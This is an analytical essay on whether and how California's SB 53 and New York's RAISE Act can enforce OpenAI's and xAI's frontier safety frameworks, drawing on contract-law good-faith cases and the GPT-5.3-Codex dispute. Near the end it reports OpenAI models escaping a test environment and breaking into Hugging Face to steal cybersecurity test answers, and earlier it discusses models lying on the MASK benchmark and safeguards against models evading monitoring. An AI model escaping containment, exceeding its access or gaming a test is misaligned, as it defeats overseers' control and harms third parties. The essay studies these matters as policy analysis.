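A fixed rule depends on a number, a date or an event, so people who agree on the facts will agree on whether the developer kept it. In the FGF, OpenAI commits to assessing the document at least once every 12 months and to publishing material changes "within 30 days of the update". xAI commits to a full risk assessment of its frontier models "at least once a year". Compliance with OpenAI's 30-day rule depends on when it publishes a material change, not on whether the change is wise.

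Most of the fixed rules in these two documents set a deadline for reviewing or publishing something and do not limit how dangerous a model may be.

The *Preparedness Framework* has a rule that sounds much firmer. If a model reaches the "Critical" threshold in cybersecurity, which roughly means that it can break into many well-protected systems without human help, OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI decided on August 7, 2026 that its Astra model might have reached this threshold. OpenAI paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks and stopped many other Astra workloads, but let some Astra training and evaluations continue under stricter security. On September 1, OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra*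 that the model met the threshold.

OpenAI could argue that it did not have to halt everything in August because the rule did not apply until September. On this reading, a model that may have reached a threshold does not yet count as having reached it. OpenAI could also argue that the stricter security was the standard it had to specify, although it did not describe it that way in the August post. Under the rule, both the start and the end of a halt depend on OpenAI's judgment.

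The halt rule is also missing from the FGF, although OpenAI copied the Critical cybersecurity threshold into that document almost word for word, as "Tier 3". So even a clear breach of the halt rule would probably not have breached California's adherence duty.

### Evaluative standards

An evaluative standard uses a term such as "adequate" or "appropriate", so somebody has to judge whether the developer met it. OpenAI writes in the FGF that it will not deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels unless it adds measures that "sufficiently minimize risk". OpenAI would break this promise by releasing a Tier 3 cyber model with no safeguards. A bad outcome would not by itself be a breach, because a model can contribute to a disaster even when its safeguards were sensible.

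Between those extremes, the state would need experts to testify that the risk was unacceptable, and OpenAI would bring experts who disagreed. The FGF describes tiers of capability but doesn't quantify acceptable risk.

Small differences in wording can change whose judgment counts. Under OpenAI's wording, a court could find that the risk was too high even though OpenAI sincerely thought otherwise. xAI will proceed with a model only if its risks "are determined to be acceptable", presumably by xAI itself, so it would meet this condition even if it made an honest mistake about the risks. However, xAI also promises "appropriate measures to ensure" that the risks "are and will remain acceptable", which gives the attorney general a way to argue that the determination was wrong.

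Evaluative words often decide when a duty begins, as in the dispute over OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex. Gallagher gives the example of Google's Frontier Safety Framework, which commits the company to new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". In February 2026, Google updated its Deep Think mode, which then scored 84.6% on a reasoning benchmark where Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1%. Google first said that its evaluations of the older model still applied, then added that it had carried out further ones. "Material" is vague, but it would be hard to argue that this increase was immaterial.

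### Duties of process

A duty of process requires the developer to take a step, such as running an evaluation, consulting a committee or writing a report, but does not control what the developer concludes. xAI describes its evaluations as "a precondition for release of our models for public use" and promises to document the results. OpenAI promises in the FGF to "document a justification" for accepting a model's risks, including the foreseeable conditions under which the justification might no longer hold.

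OpenAI would breach that duty by releasing a model without such a document, but not merely by reaching a conclusion that outside experts reject. Some process duties are also fixed rules, such as a yearly assessment, which is a required step with a deadline.

Qualifications can also weaken these duties. OpenAI says its justification will draw on recommendations from its Safety Advisory Group, a panel of company leaders, and from external experts, "as available and appropriate". This qualifier could apply only to the external experts or to the panel as well. The *Preparedness Framework* also gives OpenAI's leadership the final decision and lets them make it without the panel's participation.

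### Discretionary clauses and statements of aim

A discretionary clause leaves the decision to the developer. OpenAI writes in the FGF, "We may solicit and obtain input from external experts", and it would comply with that sentence whether or not it consulted any. xAI reserves discretion even when it determines that running a system would "materially and unjustifiably" increase the likelihood of a risk, saying that it "may temporarily fully shut down" the system. It could then leave the system running without breaching that clause, though it might breach its separate promise to keep risks acceptable. The only limits on a bare "may" are those a court implies, perhaps by borrowing from contract law.

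"As appropriate" is harder to classify. "Appropriate safeguards" is an evaluative standard, because the developer has to use some safeguards and they have to be suitable. But when "as appropriate" follows a list, it can let the developer choose which items to use. In December 2025, xAI wrote that it continued to "design and deploy the following safeguards into our models" and listed safety training, system prompts (standing instructions to the model) and filters. In June 2026 it added "as appropriate" to the sentence. Releasing a model without filters would have looked like a departure from the December text, but under the June text xAI can reply that filters weren't appropriate for that model, and the state would have to show that they were.

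A statement of aim reports what the developer hopes or plans to do. The developer could never breach the statement by failing to achieve the aim, and usually would not breach it by abandoning the aim. The false-statement duty might apply if the developer never had the plan.

xAI's record shows how little such statements can be worth. In xAI's *Risk Management Framework (Draft)* (2025), dated February 20, the company planned to publish an updated version within three months, but took six. In that version and in its December framework, xAI wrote that it planned to add thresholds based on other benchmarks. In June 2026, it removed the numerical limits it already had.

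A developer could sometimes make an aim enforceable with a small change. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) calls safety cases, which are structured, evidence-based arguments about risk, an "aspirational north star". OpenAI also wrote that structured safety documentation should be required before a company continues any frontier reinforcement learning run. If the FGF said "we will complete this documentation before continuing a run", OpenAI would have a process duty that a court could apply without deciding whether the documentation met aviation standards.

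### Exceptions

An exception releases the developer from a rule in certain circumstances. Nobody can breach an exception, but a developer that relies on one without meeting its conditions breaches the rule.

In the *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI allows itself to lower its safeguards if it can "rigorously confirm" that another developer has released a similarly dangerous model without comparable ones. It must then:

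- assess that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm;
- publicly acknowledge the change;
- keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to support that claim.

If the policy were binding, the condition about public acknowledgment would be the easiest to enforce, because a court would only have to check whether OpenAI had announced the change. A court would find it much harder to decide whether the change had meaningfully increased the risk of severe harm worldwide.

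xAI's 2025 frameworks had a looser exception. Under the heading "Deployment Decisions", the company wrote that it was "conceivable" that, for a particular type of release, the expected benefits "may outweigh the risks identified by a particular benchmark". It set no conditions and did not promise to announce when it relied on the clause. This matters for the best-known apparent breach of a fixed rule.

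### The xAI coding model

The MASK benchmark tests whether a model lies under pressure. Testers ask the model a question in a setting that gives it a reason to lie, ask about the same fact neutrally, and compare the answers. In one example, the model plays a marketing assistant at the San Diego Zoo, and a tourist asks whether the zoo has living woolly mammoths. The dishonesty rate is the share of questions on which the model has a consistent belief and contradicts it.

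On August 20, 2025, xAI's *Risk Management Framework* (2025) gave the company's criterion for deploying a system as "maintaining a dishonesty rate of less than 1 out of 2 on MASK". Six days later, xAI's *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025) reported a rate of 71.9% for a new coding model, which the company released anyway.

Gallagher describes xAI's defense as a claim that the limit didn't apply to a model designed for coding. xAI was less direct in the model card. It wrote that it did not expect people to use the model widely as a general-purpose assistant, so the MASK results "do not currently pose serious concerns". It also said that the model was less capable than Grok 4 in potentially dangerous fields, but it did not mention the limit. Elsewhere in the card, xAI acknowledged that people could use the model for general chat, and gave this as its reason for running most of the evaluations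 it had run on Grok 4.

The Information reported the breach in the week Newsom signed SB 53, three months before the law took effect, so xAI did not violate the adherence duty. But xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025), dated December 30 and written to comply with the law, kept the limit in the same words. If xAI had released the coding model in early 2026, California could have sued.

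*xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a post on the AI Lab Watch blog, argued that the limit applied "full stop", whatever the model's capabilities or use. Read alone, the sentence supports this, because xAI wrote "system deployment" without exempting any kind of system. Anyone arguing that the rule didn't cover coding models would have to rely on words that xAI didn't write.

But the post's "full stop" leaves out the exception, and the exception gives xAI a better argument. A coding model is arguably a "type of release", and MASK is certainly "a particular benchmark". xAI could add that its framework described thresholds that it "may utilize". The attorney general could answer that calling an exception conceivable is not the same as making one, and that xAI never weighed the benefits of release against the MASK result in the model card. The attorney general would probably have the better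 case, but the dispute would be closer than the gap between 71.9% and 50% suggests.

A numerical limit also depends on how the developer measures the number. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), published on April 7 while the limit was part of the company's SB 53 framework, reported a dishonesty rate of 27%. xAI used "a modified version" of MASK and did not say what it changed. The result was far enough below the 50% limit that the changes may not have mattered.

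Grok 4.20 could run as a single agent or as several agents working together. The larger gap was that xAI gave no MASK result for the multi-agent mode, because, it said, the test interfered with the instructions to the separate agents. If the limit applied to each mode, readers could not tell whether the multi-agent mode met it. xAI could reply that both modes used the same model, which it had tested.

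The MASK limit is easy to enforce, but that does not mean it protects people much. The AI Lab Watch post argued that the benchmark has almost nothing to do with catastrophic misalignment, in which a model pursues harmful goals of its own, and that the 50% limit was far too high. A model could lie on 49% of the questions and pass.

In June 2026, xAI removed the MASK limit, along with a requirement that its models answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry. Its decision now reflects "an overall judgment based on all the available evidence". The new framework also mentions reviewing "the risk tiers for each systemic risk category" but does not define any tiers, while OpenAI's FGF uses the same words and does define the tiers. SB 53 allowed xAI to make these changes as long as it published a justification. If the coding model had come out in July 2026, its score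 of 71.9% would have been one piece of evidence for xAI to weigh.

### A wrong judgment and no judgment

A developer can still break a framework that relies on its own judgment, because it has to make the judgment. Suppose a company promises to release a model only after determining that its risks are acceptable and documenting why. Two releases might go as follows:

- **A wrong judgment:** The staff finish their tests, and the company's safety panel recommends a delay. The chief executive reads the recommendation, explains in writing why she disagrees, and releases the model. Criminals later use it in a serious cyberattack.
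- **No judgment:** The launch date arrives with the tests half finished. A manager takes the previous model's justification, changes the name at the top and files it. The company releases the model, and nobody comes to any harm.

The first company made a bad decision but probably complied with its framework. The second broke its framework because no one determined whether this model's risks were acceptable, even though the model harmed nobody. If the framework had also promised that the risks *would be* acceptable, as OpenAI's comes close to doing, the state could sue the first company too, but would have to prove that the chief executive was wrong about the risk.

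Some cases are less clear. An executive might approve a release before opening the test report, or after considering only what a delay would cost. She has decided to release without deciding whether the risks are acceptable. The state could reasonably argue that this does not count as a judgment, but it would need evidence of what she considered.

Process duties are the most enforceable part of a framework that otherwise leaves decisions to the developer, because a judge can find out whether a document existed on the release date, or whether a panel received the test results, without deciding how dangerous the model was. The company cannot defend a missing document by pointing out that experts disagree about the science. Complying with a process duty also creates a record that helps show whether anyone made the judgment that a vaguer clause requires. Without such a duty, a company could claim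 afterwards that its executives had considered the risks carefully, and outsiders would have little evidence to check that claim.

A company can satisfy a process duty with a poor justification, and its leaders can read good advice and reject it. But a justification can constrain the company later. OpenAI has to record the foreseeable conditions under which its reasons for accepting a risk might no longer hold. Suppose it accepts a model's cyber risk because its filters stop nearly all attacks, and users then find a reliable way around them. If nobody at OpenAI reconsiders the risk, that record would be strong evidence that the company was no longer exercising the judgment it had promised.

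## Illusory promises and the duty to use discretion in good faith

When xAI writes in its framework that it "may" shut down a dangerous system, it stays free to leave the system running. Judges have dealt with similar wording in contract cases for more than a century. They have often held that a party with this kind of discretion must use it honestly, and sometimes that it must also use it reasonably. A framework is not a contract, so these cases do not bind a court applying SB 53 or the RAISE Act. But a judge deciding what a discretionary clause requires would probably look to them.

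### When a promise promises nothing

The usual starting point is the Restatement (Second) of Contracts, the American Law Institute's summary of American contract law, which is not a statute but which courts often follow. Section 2 defines a promise as an expression of intention to act, or not to act, in a specified way, made so that the person who receives it can justifiably think the speaker has made a commitment. "I will sell you my car on Friday" is a promise. Adding "if I feel like it" turns it into what lawyers call an illusory promise, because it still has the form of a promise but no sensible listener would think the speaker had committed to anything.

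Courts generally enforce a promise only if the other side gave something for it, which lawyers call consideration. Under section 77, a promise that lets the person making it choose between options is consideration only if each option would have been consideration by itself, or if outside events might remove the options that would not. Suppose a carpenter agrees to hold 100 chairs for a shop at a fixed price, and in return the shop promises to buy either all the chairs or none, as it prefers. Buying none would give the carpenter nothing, so the shop's promise is not consideration and the carpenter can sell the chairs to someone else.

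Section 205 imposes on each party to a contract a duty of good faith and fair dealing in performing and enforcing it, known as the implied covenant of good faith. If that duty required the shop to decide honestly whether it needed the chairs, its promise would no longer be illusory, and the carpenter would have to keep his side of the deal.

### How courts rescue open-ended promises

Lucy, Lady Duff-Gordon, was a fashion designer whose name helped sell dresses and hats. She gave Otis Wood the exclusive right to place her endorsements, subject to her approval, in exchange for half the profits. Wood sued her for endorsing products without him, and she replied that there was no contract because he had never promised to do any work. In *Wood v. Lucy, Lady Duff-Gordon* (1917), Judge Cardozo, writing for New York's highest court, rejected that defense. She could earn nothing from the deal unless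 Wood made an effort, so Cardozo held that Wood had implicitly promised reasonable efforts.

The California Supreme Court later considered a promise that depended on one side's opinion. Peter Mattei, a developer, agreed to buy land next to his planned shopping center for $57,500, on condition that he first obtained leases "satisfactory to the purchaser". The seller, Amelia Hopper, backed out. The trial court sided with her, finding the agreement illusory. Justice Spence, in *Mattei v. Hopper* (1958), reversed that decision and explained that courts apply one of two tests to such clauses:

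- If the clause is about commercial quality or whether a machine works, the court asks whether a reasonable person would be satisfied. This is an objective test.
- If it is about taste or judgment, the court asks only whether the person was honestly dissatisfied. This is a subjective test, because it depends on what that person really thought.

Spence applied the honesty test to Mattei's leases because too many things affect whether a lease is satisfactory, including its length, the rent and the tenant's finances. Under that test, Mattei still could not call good leases unsatisfactory to get out of a purchase he had come to regret.

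### Discretion that courts leave alone

Courts do not always add a limit to a party's discretion. Warner Communications held the rights to songs that Tom Waits recorded between 1972 and 1983, under contracts that let it market the recordings or "at our election refrain". In 1993, another record company asked to license four of the songs for an album. Warner had no objection but insisted on Waits's approval, and he refused. Third Story Music, which would have received royalties, sued Warner for failing to use its discretion in good faith.

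In *Third Story Music, Inc. v. Waits* (1995), Justice Epstein of the California Court of Appeal called Warner's option to do nothing "a textbook example of an illusory promise". He would have implied a duty of good faith if Warner had given nothing else, but Warner had also guaranteed minimum payments, so the contract was binding without one. Epstein concluded that judges can override an express grant of discretion only in the rare cases where the contract would otherwise be unenforceable and the parties clearly intended it to be binding.

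Epstein relied partly on a case about Lockheed's patent plan, under which the company "may, but is not obligated to" give inventors a special award. Two employees claimed that they had not received an adequate award, and they lost. OpenAI's statement that it "may solicit and obtain input from external experts" is similar, and a California court that followed the Lockheed case would not read it as a duty to consult anyone.

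New York judges are now less willing to treat such wording as unlimited. In a case about a luxury tower, a lender had "sole discretion" to assign a loan, and an investor alleged that the lender had used this power in a "backroom deal" to push the investor out. Chief Judge Wilson wrote that sole discretion "does not exculpate that party from complying with the implied covenant" (quoted in New York Appellate Digest, *A Contract Which Allows a Party "Sole Discretion" to Assign a Loan*). Four judges supported this result and three opposed it, according to the New York Courts (2026) list for May 28. The court only reinstated the claim, so the investor still has to prove it.

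### Going through the motions

In many framework clauses, the developer promises that somebody will consider something and then decide, rather than reserving the right to do as it likes. Two cases show how a person can break such a promise without making a decision that a court would call wrong.

In 1990, the actress and director Sondra Locke signed a development deal with Warner Bros. She had to offer her projects to the studio first, and it could approve or reject each one. Warner paid her the guaranteed $1.5 million and gave her an office, but it developed none of her projects. A witness recalled a Warner executive telling him, "we're not going to work with her".

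Presiding Justice Klein, in *Locke v. Warner Bros., Inc.* (1997), accepted that Warner could reject a project for any honest creative reason, and that courts should not ask whether the reason was sensible. But a jury could find that Warner "merely went through the motions" of considering Locke's work, which would breach the contract. Klein distinguished the Waits case because Warner's contract with Locke gave it discretion over her projects but no express right to refuse all work with her. The Court of Appeal sent the case back for trial without deciding whether Warner had breached the contract.

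The New York case is closer to a safety framework because it involved an organization's written review procedure. Brian Dalton, a high school student, took the SAT twice in 1991, and his score rose by 410 points. The Educational Testing Service (ETS), which ran the test, reviewed any rise of more than 350 points. Its handwriting expert thought two people had filled in the answer sheets. ETS's standard terms allowed it to cancel a score it had reason to question, but it first had to offer the student several options, including a chance to submit more information.

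Dalton sent evidence that he had been ill during the first test, results from a preparatory course that matched his higher score, and statements from a proctor and two students who remembered him at the second test. He also sent a report from his own handwriting expert. ETS consulted a second expert, who agreed with the first, and continued to question the score. Several members of its review board later testified that they had considered Dalton's presence in the room irrelevant.

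In *Dalton v. Educational Testing Service* (1995), Chief Judge Kaye held that ETS had breached its contract because, as the lower courts had found, its board never considered Dalton's evidence. ETS had no duty to investigate, and if it had considered the evidence in good faith and found it weak, the court would have interfered only with an arbitrary or irrational decision. Kaye also cited ETS's internal manual against ETS, because the manual gave a doctor's report and other test results as examples of relevant information.

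A dissenter in *Dalton v. Educational Testing Service* thought this was the wrong question, because ETS had two reports from qualified experts and its doubts were plainly rational. That would be a good answer if Dalton had complained only about ETS's conclusion, but it is weaker against his complaint that ETS invited him to send evidence and then ignored it.

The majority ordered ETS to consider in good faith Dalton's evidence that he had taken the second test himself. It did not decide whether he had, and ETS remained free to reach the same conclusion again.

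### Policies that a company writes for itself

The implied covenant cannot turn every company policy into a legal duty. John Guz had worked for the engineering company Bechtel since 1971 and lost his job in 1993 after it eliminated his unit. Bechtel's policies allowed it to dismiss employees at its option, but also described a system for ranking staff before layoffs and a practice of warning poor performers. Guz argued that good faith required Bechtel to follow these procedures even if his contract let it dismiss him for any reason.

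Justice Baxter disagreed in *Guz v. Bechtel National, Inc.* (2000). The covenant protects the benefits of the agreement the parties made and cannot add substantive duties to it. If Bechtel's procedures had become terms of Guz's contract, breaking them would itself have been a breach, and the covenant added nothing. If they hadn't, the covenant could not make them binding. The California Supreme Court sent the question of whether Bechtel had broken its layoff policies back to the lower court.

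In the same year, the court decided what happens when a company wants to drop a policy that does bind it. Pacific Bell had promised its managers in 1986 that it would retrain and reassign them if their jobs disappeared. It said it would keep the policy "so long as" no change materially affected its business plan. In October 1991, it announced that it would end the policy the following April. When former managers sued, the company chose not to argue that any such change had occurred.

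In *Asmus v. Pacific Bell* (2000), the court ruled four to three for the company. Justice Chin's majority opinion held that an employer can end a policy of indefinite duration after a reasonable time, if it gives reasonable notice and does not interfere with vested benefits. The managers argued that a promise Pacific Bell could cancel was illusory. Chin answered that the company had to follow the policy while it was in force, so the managers had received something real. Chief Justice George, dissenting, pointed out that the policy document had assured managers that the condition was not meant as an "easy out".

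*Asmus* is the closest of these cases to the adherence duty, under which a developer can amend its framework but must follow the current text. It also bears on the developer that skips an outside biosecurity test after its executives have secretly approved a new framework. Pacific Bell had to announce the change before relying on it. If a court borrowed that rule, the published text would still bind the developer on the day of the release. The analogy is imperfect because no statute gave Pacific Bell 30 days to publish a change.

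### What carries over to a framework

Contract law protects the person on the other side of a bargain. Locke and Dalton had each received a promise and given something in return, so the judges could ask what each of them was entitled to expect. A framework has no such promisee. OpenAI does not offer its framework to anyone who could accept it, and the public pays OpenAI nothing for it. Readers have no agreement with OpenAI whose benefits the covenant could protect, even if a court put them in the promisee's place because the legislators wanted the public to see how developers handle catastrophic risk.

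The lack of a bargain also removes one reason for adding limits on discretion. Cardozo and Spence added them to save agreements that would otherwise have failed for lack of consideration. A framework doesn't need consideration, because the statute makes it binding. Even if xAI's clause about shutting down a system requires nothing, xAI still has to carry out the yearly risk assessment it promised. On Epstein's reasoning, that assessment resembles Warner's guaranteed payments, so a court doesn't need to add limits to the shutdown clause.

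The largest obstacle is probably that the duty of good faith comes from contract. Nakase Law Firm's *Breach of Implied Covenant of Good Faith and Fair Dealing* cites California decisions for the rule that the covenant, as an implied contract term, "has no relation to any statutory duties". California's attorney general therefore could not simply sue a developer for breaching the covenant. The state would have to show that the developer failed to "comply with" its framework, and a judge would decide what those words require by interpreting the statute and the framework.

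However, the state can also rely on the statute. Courts presume that legislators intend their commands to have some effect. If a developer could satisfy a clause about its judgment by announcing a judgment it never made, the statutory duty to comply with that clause would have no effect. The presumption therefore gives some support for requiring the developer to actually make the judgment, much as the parties' intention to make a binding deal supported implying a duty in *Wood*.

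But the presumption does not make every sentence in a framework a commitment. SB 53 has an effect as long as frameworks contain some commitments that developers can break, and a judge who read every "may" as "must" would be writing the framework for the developer.

A requirement of honesty can rest more simply on the ordinary meaning of the developer's words. If a framework says that leadership must judge a risk acceptable, an executive who thinks it unacceptable and signs a form saying the opposite has not made the required judgment. The state can argue this without an implied covenant, and the rule in *Guz* against adding duties doesn't prevent it, because the duty is already in the text. Good faith in this sense limits what the developer can do, unlike the statutory exemption for false statements, which excuses the developer.

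It is harder to show that the developer's judgment must be reasonable as well as honest. The state could argue that Spence would have applied the reasonable-person test, because whether a filter stops dangerous requests is a question of whether something works. It could add that Mattei would mostly have borne the loss himself if he misjudged the leases, while a developer's bad judgment about a weapon could kill strangers. I find the second point stronger as policy, but it has little bearing on what the developer wrote.

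The developer has better arguments from the text and the history. The clause makes leadership the judge of whether a risk is acceptable, and that judgment depends on at least as many things as the quality of a lease does. Legislators in both states also considered banning the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk, but neither state has such a ban. A court that read "reasonably" into every clause about the developer's judgment would impose much of that standard anyway. Courts are therefore more likely to apply the honesty test, unless the developer itself wrote "reasonable" or promised a result.

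### Leaders who ignored their testers

Suppose a framework contains the sentence "we will deploy only if leadership judges the risk acceptable". Testers get past a new model's filters in 9 of 50 attempts, and each time they obtain usable advice on growing a dangerous pathogen. They recommend a month's delay. The leaders release the model the next day with a note that the risk is acceptable. Whether they complied depends on how they decided to reject the testers' recommendation.

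| What the leaders did | If the judgment must be honest | If it must also be reasonable |
|---|---|---|
| Read the report and sincerely concluded that only experts could repeat the attacks | Complied | Complied only if the evidence supported that conclusion |
| Read the report and sincerely trusted a hunch that nobody would try | Probably complied | Breached |
| Never opened the report | Probably breached | Breached |
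| Thought the risk unacceptable, but released the model to beat a rival | Breached | Breached |

The hunch might be harder to defend in New York, where a party with discretion must not use it arbitrarily or irrationally. In *Brooks v Cohen & Steers, Inc*, a case about a company committee whose decisions were final, New York appellate judges described an arbitrary decision as one that "lacks any rational factual basis". This is a weak objective limit, because leaders would breach it if they had no facts to support their decision, but not if they relied on one expert and rejected five.

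The unopened report is the hardest case. *Locke* and *Dalton* both support the state, since leaders who refuse to look at the evidence aren't really exercising judgment. But ETS had expressly invited Dalton to send information, and the sentence in this framework does not mention testers. The leaders could say that they judged the risk from what they already knew about the model. The state's case would be much stronger if another clause required testers to report to leadership before each release, because the developer would then have promised a procedure in which leaders were meant to consider the report. Internal guidance telling leaders to read test reports could also help, as ETS's manual helped Dalton, even if it was not part of the framework.

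A commercial motive does not by itself make the judgment dishonest. "Acceptable" may mean acceptable in light of the benefits, and leaders who sincerely thought the benefits outweighed the danger would have made the judgment they promised. The leaders in the last row breached the framework because they did not believe what they wrote in the note.

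## Who decides what an ambiguous framework means

Five weeks after SB 53 took effect, OpenAI released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex and said that part of its safety framework was ambiguous. A watchdog group replied that the wording was clear and that OpenAI had violated both the framework and the law. Nobody with authority to decide the question has said publicly which of them is right.

### The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute

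OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), published on February 5, announced the first model that the company treated as "High" in cybersecurity, the level below Critical in its Preparedness Framework. The model had passed OpenAI's thresholds on three sets of hacking tests and solved 12 of 15 simulated attacks on computer networks. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model was High, but it could not rule this out, so it assumed that it was. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, omitted that caveat in a post quoted by Fortune (2026), which called the model "our first model that hits 'high' for cybersecurity".

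In the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI sets out what follows from a High rating in a table. The row for cybersecurity, partly paraphrased, is:

| Capability threshold | Associated risk of severe harm | Risk-specific safeguard guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| The model removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations | Attackers could automate and multiply their attacks. "In conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability", a model that can get around sandboxes or monitoring could also undermine OpenAI's control of every other risk | High-standard security controls; High-standard safeguards against misuse for external deployment; "Require safeguards meeting High standard against misalignment", as described in Appendix C.2, "for large-scale internal deployment"; support for cyberdefense |

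Misalignment safeguards are meant to protect against a model that works against its developer's intentions. Long-range autonomy is the ability to carry out a long series of actions, such as a whole cyberattack, without human direction.

OpenAI argued that the High standard for misalignment safeguards did not apply to GPT-5.3-Codex, and did not claim to have met it. It monitored its staff's use of the model only after the fact, and acknowledged that this would not be adequate for a formal safeguards report on internal deployment. In a note near the end of the system card, OpenAI wrote that it had "recently realized" that its wording was ambiguous and could suggest that a High cybersecurity rating was enough to require the safeguards. Its "intended meaning" was that the model must also have long-range autonomy, and OpenAI had no evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex did.

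The Midas Project accused OpenAI of violating SB 53. OpenAI replied that it was "confident in our compliance", according to *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026). Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, wrote that the criteria didn't look ambiguous to him, and that OpenAI should have admitted the departure or updated its plan before the release. According to Gallagher, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz and the former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler also found the language clear. The California attorney general's office told Nolan it was committed to enforcing the state's laws, but would not confirm or deny any investigation.

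OpenAI's reported defense concerned what the Preparedness Framework meant, not whether it was the binding document. The company did not publish the FGF, its designated framework under SB 53, until May.

### Reading the row both ways

Under OpenAI's reading, each safeguard addresses a particular risk. Misuse safeguards address attackers who use the model, and misalignment safeguards address a model that escapes control by itself. OpenAI described the danger of a model escaping control as arising "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, so a model without such autonomy does not pose that danger and needs no safeguard against it. The heading "Risk-specific safeguard guidelines" supports this reading, as does OpenAI's account of how it selects safeguards, which begins with the plausible ways a risk could arise in a particular deployment.

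On the critics' reading, a model that crosses the capability threshold in the left-hand column needs every safeguard in the right-hand column, subject only to the conditions written into each one. OpenAI did include such conditions, limiting one safeguard to external deployment and another to large-scale internal deployment. It could easily have added "of models with long-range autonomy", but it didn't. On this reading, the middle column explains why OpenAI chose the safeguards but doesn't affect when they apply.

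Appendix C.2, which the disputed sentence cites, also supports the critics' reading. It lists claims OpenAI could use to show that it has dealt with the risk from a misaligned model, including "Lack of Autonomous Capability". If the safeguards applied only to models that already had long-range autonomy, OpenAI could hardly ever make that claim. The claim makes sense if the safeguards apply to every model rated High for cybersecurity and OpenAI can satisfy them by showing that a particular model cannot act alone for long.

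In a separate table, OpenAI's potential response to long-range autonomy is to require a misalignment safeguards report for any model that is High in any category. On OpenAI's reading, the disputed sentence adds little to this. OpenAI could answer that it called the appendix illustrative, and that company documents often repeat themselves. OpenAI's reading is possible, but the critics' reading fits the document better.

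The two readings also differ on the burden of proof. On the critics' reading, OpenAI had to establish that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked long-range autonomy, while on OpenAI's reading it could go ahead as long as it had no good evidence of autonomy. But OpenAI admitted that it lacked "robust evaluations" for long-range autonomy and relied on proxies such as TerminalBench, a set of tasks that a model performs through a computer's command line. A spokesperson added that internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed the result.

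The other evidence was mixed. Irregular, a security company that tested the model for OpenAI, found that the model solved none of the challenges in a benchmark of multi-stage attacks. But OpenAI wrote in the same system card that the simulated attacks suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy", and the US government's AI testing center found that the model was still making progress on difficult tasks after tens of hours. The Midas Project pointed out that OpenAI's previous, weaker model already led benchmarks for autonomous work.

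OpenAI assumed that the model had a High level of cybersecurity capability because it could not rule this out, but it assumed that the model lacked long-range autonomy when it could not properly measure it. This inconsistency is especially awkward because the definitions overlap. A model can reach the High cybersecurity threshold by automating a cyberattack from start to finish, and a model that can do this without human direction seems to have long-range autonomy as OpenAI defines it.

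### What has happened since

In July 2026, two OpenAI models, one of them unreleased, escaped from a test environment and broke into another AI company, Hugging Face, to steal the answers to a cybersecurity test. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, said the model responsible "clearly has long-range autonomy, so where are the safeguards now" (Nolan, 2026, *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has …*). These were later models, so the incident does not prove that GPT-5.3-Codex had long-range autonomy. But if Johnston is right about them, the Preparedness Framework called for misalignment safeguards for them even as OpenAI reads it.

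By July, the disputed sentence probably no longer had legal force for new conduct. In the FGF, OpenAI kept most of the wording of the High cybersecurity threshold, as "Tier 2", but replaced the sentence about misalignment safeguards with a promise of "appropriate safety mitigations". When it announced the FGF, OpenAI (2026) said the Preparedness Framework was still "the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks, but the adherence duty applies to the FGF. OpenAI therefore no longer needs to win the argument about February's wording to defend a new release in California.

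The attorney general has since acted against OpenAI over other events. He opened a formal investigation into the Hugging Face incident in August and served a subpoena in late September, according to the California Attorney General's Office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). In November he sued the company, alleging that it misled and endangered the public by knowingly developing and testing models without the necessary safeguards and monitoring, according to the office's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026). A court could decide that case without interpreting the sentence disputed in February, and no court appears to have interpreted it yet.

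### Who has the power to interpret

The developer interprets its framework first, because its staff have to act on it. Gallagher notes that no independent body can resolve a dispute over its meaning before a model ships, so the developer's reading prevails until somebody sues. In the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI gave its Safety Advisory Group the "final determination" when it is unclear whether the framework covers a model, but did not give the group that power over other ambiguities. SB 53 lets a developer write and amend its framework but does not make the developer's interpretation conclusive.

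California's attorney general decides which disputes reach a court, because only he can sue for penalties under SB 53. He can also subpoena evidence of how the people who wrote a framework understood it. The act does not let him make binding rules about what frameworks mean. He can give certain public officials formal legal opinions, which California courts respect but do not have to follow. A settlement might have more practical effect, since the developer could agree to follow a particular reading from then on.

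A court makes the final decision about what an ambiguous framework means. In California, the meaning of a written document is generally a question of law for the judge, unless it depends on conflicting testimony or other disputed evidence.

The Office of Emergency Services receives incident reports and summaries of internal-use risks, and it can accept certain federal rules as a substitute for California's incident-reporting rules. SB 53 does not authorize it to interpret a developer's framework. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that another agency, the California Department of Technology, can recommend updates to the statute's definitions, but the legislature would have to adopt them.

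New York's new office in the Department of Financial Services can do more because it can issue regulations (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). It probably couldn't declare what a sentence in OpenAI's framework means, because the attorney general brings the cases and a court decides them. But it could try to prevent disputes over meaning. For example, it might require developers to publish, at least 30 days before a release, any interpretation the release depends on, though whether its powers go that far is untested.

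From 2028, auditors in Illinois will have to interpret developers' frameworks to report on compliance. Their reports presumably won't bind a court, but they would be reading the frameworks as outsiders with access to the company's records.

### Rules a court might borrow

California's SB 53 has no rules for interpreting frameworks, so a judge would probably borrow the rules for interpreting contracts and statutes. The judge would start with the ordinary meaning of the words in context, which favors the critics in the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute.

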